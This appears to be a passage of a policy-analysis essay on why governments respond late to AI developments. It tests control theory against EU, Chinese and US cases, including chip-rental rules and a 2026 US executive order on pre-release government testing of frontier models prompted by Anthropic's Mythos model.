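David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a related difficulty, known as *Collingridge's dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can easily redirect it but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and companies depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

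France proposed duties for the developers of general-purpose AI systems in 2022, while it held the EU Council presidency, but its government opposed binding rules for foundation models in late 2023. The 2022 text may not have been France's own preference, because a country that holds the presidency has to act partly as a broker. Still, by late 2023 France had gained a company to protect, Mistral, and better knowledge of the technology had not made it keener on regulation.

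*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) suggests a partial solution. It distinguishes rules on what developers may do from rules on how they do it, such as duties to document and report. It argues that uncertainty is a reason to adopt the second kind early, because such rules produce the evidence that later decisions need. Biden's reporting duty followed this logic, but its short life shows a practical weakness of the approach, since a president who disliked the duty could revoke it before it had produced much evidence.

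### Where the control account fails

Based on Leveson's control theory, we would expect officials to revise a rule when feedback disproves a belief behind it, and mostly to leave it alone otherwise. The American cases contradict both expectations. Trump revoked Biden's order without any new evidence about AI, and officials knew for four years that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad before they restricted the practice.

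The theory works best for a controller with a single goal and a single picture of the process, such as a thermostat. The CAC came fairly close when it wrote its first draft alone, but a legislature has neither. When 499 members of the European Parliament voted for the AI Act in June 2023, some probably cared most about civil rights and others about copyright or European industry, and they may not have agreed about what a foundation model could do. It is therefore hard to say what "Parliament believed" beyond the assumptions in the text.

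The same is true of a divided administration. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rented-chip rule, and *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the list of restricted buyers, but that the decision belonged to Commerce. Trump described "two different views" and called both acceptable. These officials were probably working from much the same information about Megaspeed.

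Leveson allows for several controllers who give conflicting commands, so a defender of the theory could treat each department, party group or member state as a controller with its own beliefs and goals. That is more realistic, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because the defender can say that someone's beliefs were corrected if a rule changes, and that another controller blocked the change if it doesn't. Testing the theory properly would mean identifying the officials who could decide, and what each of them believed, before looking at the outcome, and public records rarely allow that.

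### Missing information or discounted information?

A government may act late because its officials lacked the relevant fact, knew it but gave it too little weight, or understood it but preferred another goal. Better reporting helps only if they lacked the fact.

GPT-4 is the clearest example of information that officials lacked, because OpenAI had trained it but not announced it when the White House published its Blueprint. ChatGPT is a more mixed example. Officials could have learned about the abilities of language models from GPT-3, but even OpenAI could not have known that so many people would use ChatGPT within two months of its release.

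Anyone could read about DeepSeek's costs in the V3 report, so reporting requirements would have added little. American officials either overlooked the report or didn't think it important until investors reacted.

Chip rental is a different case because the Bureau of Industry and Security had acknowledged the gap in writing and backed a bill to close it. When the rule came out, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, described loopholes China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Doubts about legal authority and disagreements between departments delayed the rule more than ignorance of the gap did.

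Officials may also accept an unwelcome effect of a policy and keep the policy anyway. Critics had long warned that chip controls would push China to make its own chips. By early 2025, according to Rhodium Group, American policymakers had implicitly accepted this drawback. Repeating the warning would not have changed the controls, because the people in charge already agreed with it.

People may discount warnings because they sincerely doubt them or because doing so serves their interests. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. They consider that record one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. They also describe how tobacco and fossil fuel interests called for more research to delay regulation, and they see a risk of the same tactic in AI policy. In 2024, members of Congress who opposed a California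 bill on advanced models wrote that there was little scientific evidence that such models caused mass casualties. That was true, but it was weak evidence of safety, because developers kept some of the relevant evidence to themselves and some of the models in question did not exist yet. The opponents' demand for evidence was also partly legitimate, since a rule against an imagined danger can burden companies without protecting anyone.

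### A check from 2026: Claude Mythos Preview

The three releases from 2022 to 2025 are a small sample, and people remember them partly because governments acted afterwards. A later surprise is a modest check. In the week of 6 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser". The company limited access to about 40 technology companies because it feared attackers would misuse the model.

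Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting on 7 April to warn them about the cyber risks of Anthropic's Mythos model (Reuters, 2026, *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model*). Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said there was definitely some urgency and officials were taking every step they could. The Bank of Canada also met Canada's large banks about the model (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026, *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü*). Banks' fear of an outage in the payment system helped trigger Bessent's concern (Mueller, 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*).

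Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, 56 days after the bank meeting. It set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to others. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that classified tests will measure the models' hacking abilities, and that the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models qualify. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies coordinate how they find and fix software flaws.

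By the same test as the earlier cases, the order scores about three:

- **On record: ½.** The administration had publicly favoured a hands-off approach, but this was a policy preference and not a stated belief about what AI could do to software.
- **Cited: 1.** Bessent, Powell and Hassett all responded to Mythos by name within days.
- **Answers the new fact: 1.** The tests and the clearinghouse deal directly with AI that finds security flaws.
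- **No equal rival: ½.** Mythos led the administration to speed up work on AI policy that had already begun, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

The case for causation may be slightly stronger than its score indicates, because several other pressures worked against the order. Technology companies objected to parts of it, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly complained to the president in person. Trump cancelled a signing planned for 21 May, saying he did not want to weaken the United States in its competition with China. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called the resulting order a drastic change of position. The administration probably had a pressing reason to act against its own stated preference and its allies' lobbying.

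Lobbying did affect the order's content. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and officials had also considered requiring government approval before release. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes Sacks welcoming the cut to 30 days because it let companies take part "without delaying new model releases". As in Europe and China, a surprise made officials act, and companies then helped decide how far the officials went.

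Mythos also resembled a focusing event more closely than ChatGPT did. It revealed a specific possible harm to an identifiable group, the banks, and it reached officials and the press within the same few days.

The government had some information. Anthropic was in ongoing talks about the model with the federal cybersecurity agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Reporter.gr's *Στο μικροσκόπιο της Fed το AI «Mythos»*. The previous November, the company had disclosed that a Chinese group used Claude to automate attacks on companies and governments. So specialists in Washington could see the danger growing for months before cabinet members treated it as urgent.

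The information was also badly distributed. The Federal Reserve helped warn banks about Mythos but had no access to the model, and so could not test it, for at least three months after the meeting (*The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026)). Some of those banks were already using Mythos to find and fix their own weaknesses.

The June order could improve this if developers cooperate. Some had been submitting models to the Commerce Department for testing for a few years. In May the department announced similar agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft, though the details later disappeared from its website (iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*). Developers can still decline, and the order forbids agencies from using it as authority to require a licence.
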